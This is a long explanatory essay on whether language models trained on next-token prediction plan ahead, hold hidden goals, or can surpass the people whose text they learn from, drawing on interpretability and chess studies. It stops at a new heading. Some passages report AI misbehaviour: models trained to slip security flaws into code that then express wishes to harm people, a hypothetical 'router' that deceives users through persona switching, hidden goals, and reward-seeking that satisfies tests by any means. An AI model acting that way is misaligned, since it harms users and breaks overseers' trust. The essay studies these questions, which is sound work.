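Attention lets the computation at the fiftieth token reuse numbers that the network computed at the tenth. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the tenth token partly to improve the prediction at the fiftieth, even though the recorded text stays the same.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much language models prepare for later tokens. They distinguish pre-caching, in which the network computes something that doesn't help the current prediction but will help later ones, from breadcrumbs, in which the computations that help the current prediction also help later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, which can still use earlier computations, but training doesn't adjust those computations to improve later predictions.

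They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. The network receives a stream of random numbers and must sometimes output a sum of the sines of the previous ten. It does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives, even though that sine may never be needed. In one version of the task, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached an error of 0.003. The myopic one reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero.

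On English text, an ordinary network with the design of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28, only slightly better than the 3.40 of a myopic one. A network that couldn't use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues also tested models of up to 2.8 billion weights and found that pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. They made these models myopic by further training ordinary finished models, so this comparison is less clean than the GPT-2 one.

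The size of the gap also depends on the text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained very small networks on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic networks learned parts of speech and other basic grammar about as well as the ordinarily trained ones.

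Researchers can often decode upcoming tokens from a network's internal numbers a few steps early. Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to see which internal features make this possible. The features that helped most tended to be ones that mattered for the immediate next token, as expected under the breadcrumbs explanation. Being able to decode a future token is therefore poor evidence that the network is planning to write it.

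### Planning towards a rhyme

Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activations and observing what it writes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

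*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits (backward planning).

Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The smallest of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The version with 14 billion weights produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made it choose "an" less often.

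Longer plans were rare. In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could push the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found forward planning but no clear backward planning.

Models differ in how they produce rhymes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information when it wrote the rhyme. The others relied on the rhyming word in the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two smaller models. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, but the corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not. How far ahead a network computes also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning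 in Language Models* (2025), small networks trained on text from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths carried information about tokens much further ahead.

None of this conflicts with pure prediction. Poets choose words with the rhyme in mind, so someone predicting a poet's next word should consider the rhyme too. Suppose that after the carrot line, 60 per cent of poets plan to end the next line with "rabbit" and 40 per cent with "habit". If half of the first group and 5 per cent of the second begin with "His hunger was like", the right probability for that opening is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A network has to take the possible endings into account to get this number right.

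A network that steered would instead give "His hunger was like" a probability above 0.32, because that opening made the rest of the poem easier to predict or served some other end. The rhyme experiments show that a next-token predictor can look ahead, contrary to a common claim, but they didn't test whether it steers towards some futures over others.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction training may weaken the pressure to plan. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, the training text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the wrong article. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had also undergone post-training, so we can't tell from these results how much of the planning came from prediction training alone.

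### Whether a predictor could contain something that steers

A stronger challenge to *Simulators* is that a network may have to search for good solutions itself in order to predict capable people, such as a grandmaster choosing a move or an engineer working on a design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, makes the related point that these networks are trained to predict people, not to imitate them. If training builds machinery that searches for ways to reach a goal, the argument goes, that machinery might start to pursue its own goal across many texts.

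The loss can't rule out that a network predicts text to serve some hidden goal. Such a network could give the same probabilities on the training text as one that predicts with no further goal. The two would then have the same loss, and the training program would treat them alike. They would differ only in some later situation where the hidden goal called for a different token.

But a network can search for ways to achieve a character's goal without having a goal itself, just as a novelist can plan a burglar's best route into a bank without wanting the money. The search process could take the goal as an input that changes from text to text. A hidden goal that never improved predictions is also less likely because it would take up capacity that the network could use to lower its loss. How much less likely depends on how training selects among networks that predict equally well, and nobody has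 a good theory of that.

The mechanisms researchers have found inside networks so far look piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen report that models use one mechanism for "a" and "an" and another for couplets, and that they learn to plan in common cases before rare ones. If a single planner with its own goals were at work, the mechanisms would probably be more uniform. But the models they studied are small by current standards, and the tasks are simple.

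The same lack of uniformity is also a problem for the label "simulator". Critics can fairly say that calling the network a simulator infers its mechanism from its training objective, just as calling it an agent does. *Simulators* describes the best possible predictor, which a real network only approximates.

Rofin and colleagues, for example, trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid, from lists of earlier moves. They then tried to read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and were more successful for squares that affected which moves were legal next than for squares that didn't. A program that simulated the game would need to track every square, since any of them may matter later. The network learned the squares that didn't affect the next move only indirectly, through their use in later predictions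 and because it applies the same weights at every position in the list. The OLMo3 model that switched between continuing a list of answers and doing the subtraction is another case where the learned rule was less consistent than a law of physics.

"Simulator" is therefore a good description of what the prediction loss favours, and a reasonable first guess about how a base model behaves. It is still a hypothesis about how the model works internally.

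### Whether loss or reward becomes the goal

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general case against inferring a system's goal from its training objective. He argued that reward is "not the optimization target" of a system trained by reinforcement learning, because in training it only strengthens the computations that led to it. Many people had assumed that such a system would come to want reward.

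Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever produced the passing code, which might be a tendency to write correct programs, to satisfy tests by any means, or to seek a high score for its own sake. All three earn the same reward as long as they produce the same code. Turner thought the third was the least likely, since a system that has never acted for the sake of reward has no such tendency to strengthen.

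Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the same forum, distinguishes success metrics from target states. A success metric measures how well a learner did, and a target state is what the learner acts to bring about. People learn and act at the same time, so the two are easy to confuse in ourselves. They are separate in a model that has stopped training, because it keeps acting after the feedback has ended.

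Turner has since changed his mind about one step of the argument, because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward could therefore already be present at that point, and reinforcement learning could strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

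The same reasoning applies to base models. Low loss is a measure of success, and nothing in the training procedure requires the network to have low loss as a goal. So the training objective doesn't by itself justify the claim that a base model "only wants to predict the next token", whether people mean it as a reassurance or a warning.

### What post-training does to the character

Most people talk to a model that has also had post-training. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think it is still largely right to describe such a model as a simulator playing a character. Under their persona selection model, a base model learns to portray many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including janus.

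On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it also began to express wishes to harm people. This is easier to explain if the network inferred that the speaker is the kind of person who sabotages code than if training only taught a coding habit. The wider change didn't appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because following a request is weak evidence of the speaker's character. A similar inference led Codex to write worse code after buggy examples, but that effect lasted only as long as the prompt.

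Studies of the networks' internals support this. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activations that tracks how Assistant-like the current speaker is. It also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training apparently moved the speaker along this existing direction.

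It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views between two extremes. In the "operating system" view, the network remains neutral and only the characters it simulates have goals. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

The "router", a simple mechanism that determines which character speaks, is between them. Suppose developers train a model to answer well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to switch from Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. This would deceive the user even though neither Alice nor Bob ever lies, and studying the characters separately wouldn't reveal it.

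One of their experiments shows the difference between the likely token and the preferred one. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, including ones where tails was the good outcome, it consistently favoured the result that the Assistant would prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

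For a fair coin, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.69. Counting only the two outcomes, the post-trained model's probabilities give an expected loss of about 2.25. The model has become much worse at predicting coin flips, and its errors favour the outcome the Assistant would want. Because the Assistant doesn't control how the coin lands, this is good evidence that post-training can do more than select a character and then predict that character's words.

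It is weaker evidence about what has changed inside the network. Marks and colleagues point out that the network may have acquired its own preferences, that it may now predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything it writes. They also report evidence against a "strong shoggoth", a network with a settled agenda of its own. One would expect such a network to show its agenda outside the chat format too, but they rarely see that. For example, when given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might.

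The persona selection model is hard to refute, because its authors attribute many mistakes unlike those humans make, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the network portraying the Assistant imperfectly. They say they are "genuinely uncertain" which view is right. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, also leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

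The answer may change as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy, so whatever drives their play can't be a character from human text. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a language model more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't come from such a character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression is that the Assistant character remained as good a guide to their models' behaviour as before.

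## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Chess programs that learned from wins and losses overtook the best human players years ago. Many people doubt that a model trained only to predict human text could do the same in any field. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People wrote the training text, so it shows only what people can do.
2. The prediction loss rewards a model for matching that text.
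3. So a model trained only with this loss can't become more capable than people.

The argument is still common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says an imitator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give a more careful version in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation alone probably can't reach superhuman intelligence in many important fields, because existing human data doesn't contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. They imagine a model trained on human thoughts and answers from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. A model trained on texts from 1,000 years ago might use God, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these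 ideas by testing them against the world, which a model trained only on text can't do.

The conclusion is vague in two places. "People" could mean the average writer, the best writer or all writers combined. A model's capability could mean what its network can compute or what appears in its text.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "3233, 53, 61". The writer picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them, but a model reads the product first, so it has to factor 3233 to predict what follows. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but no published method can recover the factors in a practical time on existing machines. A model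 would face a similar problem with a list of hashes, the scrambled codes that computers use to check passwords, each followed by the original text. Hashes are easy to compute but designed to be infeasible to reverse.

These tasks are hard because of the order of the text. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the post, observed that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. Authors also write down much that they didn't have to work out. A scientist writing a results section reports what the experiment showed, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

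*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A report describes a patient with confusion and tremors, then continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor writing the report has the laboratory result, but the model has to predict it from the symptoms. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent, its loss is 1.61 when the next word is "normal", compared with 0.36 when it is "elevated". After seeing "normal", training slightly strengthens whatever in the network favoured that word. Over many reports, the model could learn patterns that the doctors who wrote them had never noticed.

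This example undermines the first premise as well as the second. The word "normal" came from a blood sample and depended little on the doctor's skill. Human text is full of such measurements, so it contains information about the world that its writers didn't understand. Babylonian scribes recorded eclipses for centuries. To predict the next entry, a model would have to learn when eclipses happen, whatever the scribes thought caused them. Silver and Sutton are still right that some knowledge would be out of reach, since a model couldn't discover radio waves from Babylonian records. But that limit comes from the data, and changing the loss wouldn't remove it for a model trained only on those records.

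### Whether a hard task makes a capable model

Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, agreed that the task doesn't stop at human ability but thought the comparison was confused. On one theory, human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes as a close analogue of next-token prediction. Predicting all sensory input perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which requires a brain to model the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. Neither people nor language models come anywhere near perfection, so we learn little about either by comparing perfect performance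 on their tasks.

Kulveit also argued that a limited system puts its capacity where it reduces prediction error most. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but this doesn't tell us much about how their minds work. The factoring example has the same weakness. Suppose one training token in a billion is the first three digits of a large prime factor. A blind guess among 900 possibilities has a loss of about 6.8, so learning to factor perfectly would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.00000001, far less than getting slightly better at predicting commas would.

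Yudkowsky answered that the post disputed a narrower claim, that a model learning to imitate human text has no reason to acquire abilities humans lack. The medical report is enough to refute this claim, because abilities beyond a human's would improve the prediction. Kulveit accepted this conclusion but still rejected the argument's comparison of the two tasks. So the loss doesn't limit a model to human ability, but how capable a real model becomes depends on its size, design and data.

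Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point, that the difficulty of a task matters only when we also say how well someone performs it. His example was a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but winning a third of the games shows no skill, because random play does that too.

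Christiano then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. We can't tell which from the loss. One test is to have a model predict how a news story will end, and separately have it predict the words of a person reasoning about the ending step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since models also pick up much tacit knowledge that people lack.

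The answer affects what kind of superhuman ability to expect. A model that diagnoses patients from patterns in millions of reports could surpass doctors without reasoning as they do. One that relies on copied reasoning needs good reasoning to copy, though it might apply that reasoning faster and to more subjects than any one person could. Christiano thought a nearly perfect predictor would have little use for copied reasoning, but that AI would transform the world well before models became that accurate.

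A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question "academic in 2024", because developers now add synthetic data and reinforcement learning to training. The question is still useful for working out which of a finished model's abilities came from prediction.

### Ability in the network and ability in the text

Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. She performs the mistakes she correctly guesses the character would make, but that doesn't make her error-prone herself. A base model's network could likewise be more capable than its usual output shows.

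A commenter called titotal gave the example of a very advanced model trained on every human chess game. The model would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. But it would use that understanding to play as Carlsen does, so Stockfish, a chess engine built to win, would easily beat it. In this example, the model's play is limited to human level even if its network is capable of more.

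Some chess models let researchers examine this gap directly. Maia-3 predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the rating enters the network as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play. The strong-play list makes up 24 per cent of the blend at a rating of 1200, typical of an intermediate club player in the United States, and 42 per cent at 2100, the level of a local champion.

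*Playing Dumb* (2026) examines a chess transformer that simulates players at 11 skill levels. When simulating the weakest players, it chose the best move only 14.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a new output layer to pick moves from the network's internal numbers, using only cases where the network was simulating the strongest players. When the network simulated the weakest players, this layer found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time. A layer trained on all the skill levels was at most 2.9 percentage points better at any level.

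So even while it simulated a beginner, the network held most of the information needed to find the best move, in much the same form as when it simulated an expert. This is stronger evidence than Codex writing more bugs when its prompt contains buggy code, because the researchers recovered the better answer from the same computation that produced the worse one. But they had to train the new layer on the best moves, so the result doesn't show that the network contained any chess knowledge that strong players lack.

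### Why an exact imitator can't beat its best teacher

Users of a model see its text, so the ceiling argument matters most when applied to output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of it. Suppose k experts produce the training data. In each situation x, one expert, chosen at random with equal probability, picks an output y, and expert i does so with probabilities fᵢ(y | x). A model that minimises the prediction loss learns the average of the experts:

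f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Let R(f) be the expected reward of answering according to f. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the reward of the average is the average of the rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

If three players find the best move 30, 40 and 65 per cent of the time, a model that imitates them by sampling from its predictions at temperature 1 finds it 45 per cent of the time, which is their average. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any set of probabilities, so more data or a larger network wouldn't help. In this setting, the ceiling is lower than the usual argument claims, because the model matches the best player only if all the players are equally good.

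Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model earns more reward than every expert who produced its data. They proved that a model achieves this at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it does so under greedy decoding.

A single careless expert is enough to meet the condition. Suppose a player picks the best of four moves 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Counting lucky guesses, the player makes the best move 55 per cent of the time and each wrong move 15 per cent of the time. A model that imitates the player exactly does the same when it samples, but greedy decoding makes the best move every time because it always picks the most probable one.

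Several specialists can also meet the condition, even if each is wrong about most things. Suppose five experts each know one of five subjects and guess among 20 possible answers on the other four. Each expert is right on 24 per cent of questions. On any given question, the average of their predictions gives the right answer a probability of 0.24 and each of the 19 wrong answers 0.04. Sampling from this average is therefore right 24 per cent of the time, the same as each expert, while greedy decoding is always right. Lowering the temperature acts as a majority vote among the experts, in which the right answer wins because the wrong guesses are spread over many answers.

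### Chess models that outplayed their sources

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess, which hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating, given as text, one character at a time. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

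At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures their advantage over those players disappeared, as expected from the proof. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its players at any temperature.

The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games that the 1000-rated model played against Stockfish's easiest level. Stockfish itself estimated the value of each move:

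| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain was about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than 5. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for a while and then blunder at a decisive moment, and a majority vote may avoid that blunder. A rating of 1500 is still modest, and the model had a less than even chance of beating Stockfish's easiest level.

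Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They measured how widely players' choices were spread in common positions and found that the spread shrank as the rating limit rose. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames, because few middlegame positions occur often enough to measure. A small network that never sees the board might also find it hard to play above 1500 whatever its data, and the ratings alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

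Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit outside chess. Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures. This supports the claim that low temperatures remove errors, though they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

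### When the common answer is wrong

Majority voting fails when most people share the same error, as on the Australian forum. A tempting trap in chess has the same effect. Suppose that in 80 positions out of 100 the best move is also the most popular, and players find it 60 per cent of the time. In the other 20, most players fall for the same bad move, and only 30 per cent find the best one. An average player finds the best move in 54 positions. A greedy model finds it in 80, but plays the popular bad move in the other 20.

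A master who finds the best move in 90 positions would still beat this model, even if the master's own games were in the training data. Adding more games wouldn't help if the new players made the same choices in the same proportions. The model could predict the master well if the context identified the master as the player. Otherwise, its predictions would reflect all the players' moves, of which the master's are only a small share.

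*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found a similar limit in groups of language models that discussed questions and agreed on an estimate. Three copies of Google's Gemini, the best single model, were more accurate than mixed groups. The paper's term for this is "expert dominance", which means that a crowd can't beat a systematically better member when the biases are shared. A base model averages its sources within one network, whereas these were separate models, but in both cases the combined answer has to beat the best member's, and adding worse members with the same biases makes that harder.

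### Experts who write about what they know

The proof that an exact imitator can't beat its best source assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, people write more about some subjects than others; lawyers, for example, write more about law than doctors do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes three ways a model can outdo its sources: skill denoising (its term for the majority-vote effect), skill selection and skill generalisation.

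They tested all three with invented facts, so that a model couldn't already know the answers. They took the structure of a real database, replaced the names with fictional ones, and created artificial experts, each of whom believed some true facts and some false ones. From each expert's beliefs they generated short paragraphs of sentences such as "The employer of A is B", and they trained GPT-2 to predict this text. In the denoising test, each expert knew as little as 20 per cent of the facts and made errors independently. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' level.

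Skill selection works because some experts write more about the subjects they know. Suppose a doctor is right about 95 per cent of medical questions and 30 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each is right 62.5 per cent of the time across both subjects. Suppose also that the doctor writes 90 per cent of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90 per cent of the legal text. A model that samples from its predictions at temperature 1 is then right 88.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30), so it beats both experts without a lower temperature.

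For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model which matches their combined text can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r_a and r_b are the experts' rewards on a question, g_a and g_b are their shares of the text about it, and E is the average over the test questions. For the condition to hold, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In the earlier proof, the experts wrote equal shares, so g_a − g_b was always zero and the condition could never hold.

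The experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise, and each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model still reached almost perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the experts stuck to their own areas. The experts' false beliefs seem to have been random rather than shared, so the test was easier than learning from text that repeats a common misconception. Far more people repeat the warning about cracking knuckles than have studied joints, and on such subjects the people who know best may write only a small share of the text.

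### Combining what different people know

In skill selection, at least one writer knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know that Mira was born in Osteva, and another that Jon is the mayor of Osteva. Neither could complete "The mayor of the birthplace of Mira is", but a model trained on text from both experts has both facts in its training data.

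Combining facts from different experts was much harder. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and taught it the format with 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could know. It learned nearly all the individual facts but correctly combined facts from different experts only 34 per cent of the time. Simple shortcuts, based on which names often appear together, scored 20 per cent. Rephrasing the individual facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

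When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right. Writing "Osteva" first splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. In this task, at least, the model does better by writing out steps than by predicting the answer directly, which supports the second half of Christiano's suggestion. The written reasoning lets the model do better than any single writer, although each fact it uses came from one of them.

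Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources has even in part. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but AlphaGo also learned from games against itself, so it doesn't clearly show that learning from human examples alone can produce such an ability. Neither do the AI systems that have recently proved open problems in mathematics, because their developers trained them for reward as well as prediction.

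## Asking a model to simulate an optimal mind

People who want an expert answer from a language model often tell it to be an expert. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that a similar request could take a text predictor beyond human ability. If the base network is smart enough, you can ask it what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the network could probably extrapolate how one would behave.

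If asking a model to simulate an optimal mind works, developers can leave the prediction loss as it is, because a sentence in the prompt makes the likely continuation the best one.

### Sutskever's argument

Patel asked where the network would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. His argument has three steps:

1. To predict people's words well, a network has to understand what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.
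2. A network that understands how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour can work out how someone with a new combination of characteristics would behave.
3. So it can predict what a person with far greater mental ability than the rest of us would say, and a prompt can ask for this.

Sutskever also set a limit, saying that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

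A chess experiment gives some support to the first step. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games, which listed the moves but not the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a simple classifier to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 using the network's internal activations. The classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time for the larger network, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network of the same design. Learning to predict moves had led the network to estimate the player's skill, because strong and weak players move differently.

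Sutskever's argument requires more than this. A concertgoer can recognise a great pianist without knowing how to play, and a network might likewise recognise strong play without having learned everything that makes a player strong. The first step of his argument therefore describes a nearly perfect predictor better than it describes any real one.

In this argument, "extrapolate" covers two tasks. One is to find the people in the training data who know the answer and predict what they would write. The other is to go beyond all of them. Finding the right people requires only conditioning, that is, restricting the predictions to cases that fit the evidence in the prompt.

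### The prompt as evidence about the author

Suppose experts write 20 per cent of the text on some subject and are right 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else is right 15 per cent of the time. If nothing in the context indicates who is writing, a perfect predictor that samples its answers is right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30 per cent of the time. More generally, if e is the probability that the author is an expert, the chance of a right answer is

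0.9e + 0.15(1 − e) = 0.15 + 0.75e.

A prompt can raise e by including something that experts write more often than other people do, such as correct technical vocabulary. To raise e from 20 to 70 per cent, a clue must be about nine times as common in experts' text as in everyone else's. A second, independent clue of the same strength then raises e to 95.6 per cent.

| Evidence in the prompt | Chance of an expert author | Chance of a right answer |
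|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| One strong clue | 70% | 67.5% |
| Two strong clues | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Certainty | 100% | 90% |

The first clue more than doubles the model's accuracy, so it makes sense to put effort into prompts. But no clue can raise accuracy above 90 per cent, because no author in the data is more accurate than that.

A base model's answer depends on who tends to write the words in the prompt, who can differ from the kind of person the words describe. Suppose 1 per cent of experts' texts open with "As a world-leading expert", and 2 per cent of other people's do, because real experts seldom need to say so. After this opening, the chance that the author is an expert falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and the chance of a right answer falls from 30 to 23 per cent. A base model that predicts well would therefore give worse answers after this opening.

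The 90 per cent ceiling applies to sampling from experts who are all equally good. A low temperature could remove errors that experts make at random, as it did in the chess models that outplayed the players they were trained on. If different experts know different things, a model could also do better than any one of them by predicting the right expert for each question. But if every expert gets the remaining 10 per cent of questions wrong in the same way, neither method helps, and the model has to find answers that none of the experts would give.

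### Going beyond the best author

To simulate an expert better than any in its training data, a network must have learned something about expertise that would still hold for such an expert. Long addition shows how this could happen. Suppose novices get 10 per cent of digits wrong and experts 1 per cent. On a 20-digit sum, novices are right 12 per cent of the time and experts 82 per cent. A network could predict both groups by learning the correct procedure and inferring an error rate from the context. If a prompt led it to infer an error rate of zero, it would add perfectly, although nobody in its training data did.

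This works because a perfect adder differs from an expert in the same way that an expert differs from a novice, but the network must also represent that difference as a quantity it can reduce further. A network that had learned separate habits for novices and experts might predict the training text just as well, but it would have no such quantity to reduce. The loss can't correct bad extrapolation, because the training text contains no perfect adders to compare it with.

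Many advances don't continue an existing trend. Better eighteenth-century physicists made fewer mistakes with Newton's mechanics. Extending that trend gives a physicist who never makes a mistake with Newton's mechanics but still doesn't know about relativity.

It is also easier to extrapolate how often someone would be right than what they would say. If school pupils get 40 per cent of a test right, undergraduates 60 per cent and professors 80 per cent, a straight line puts the next level at 100 per cent. But we can't use that line to work out the answers to the questions the professors got wrong.

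Those answers could come from what the network has learned in order to predict other text. *Simulators* argues that the most capable behaviour in a dataset doesn't limit what a model can learn from it, because the records together reflect the structure of the world that produced them. For example, a network that had learned the timing of eclipses from old records could use that knowledge when simulating an astronomer of great insight.

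But the network would have to connect "insightful" with what it has inferred about the world, rather than with what insightful people usually write. Where the two differ, training rewards predicting what people wrote, so the network learns that even the best astronomers in its data get certain eclipses wrong. The data don't determine whether it would predict correct answers from a still better astronomer.

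The chess model ALLIE has the same problem. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games, each preceded by the two players' ratings. Like Maia-3, ALLIE receives a rating as a blend of weak and strong play, where weak means a rating of 500 and strong means 3000. A rating of 2500 becomes 80 per cent strong and 20 per cent weak. The formula also accepts 3500, a rating no human has reached, which becomes 120 per cent strong and −20 per cent weak. But ALLIE was never trained on such a blend, so it might not play better, just strangely.

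Even if a base model extrapolates in the right direction, it might still predict fiction as the continuation of a request for superhuman insight, whatever character it portrays.

### Leading the model through the work

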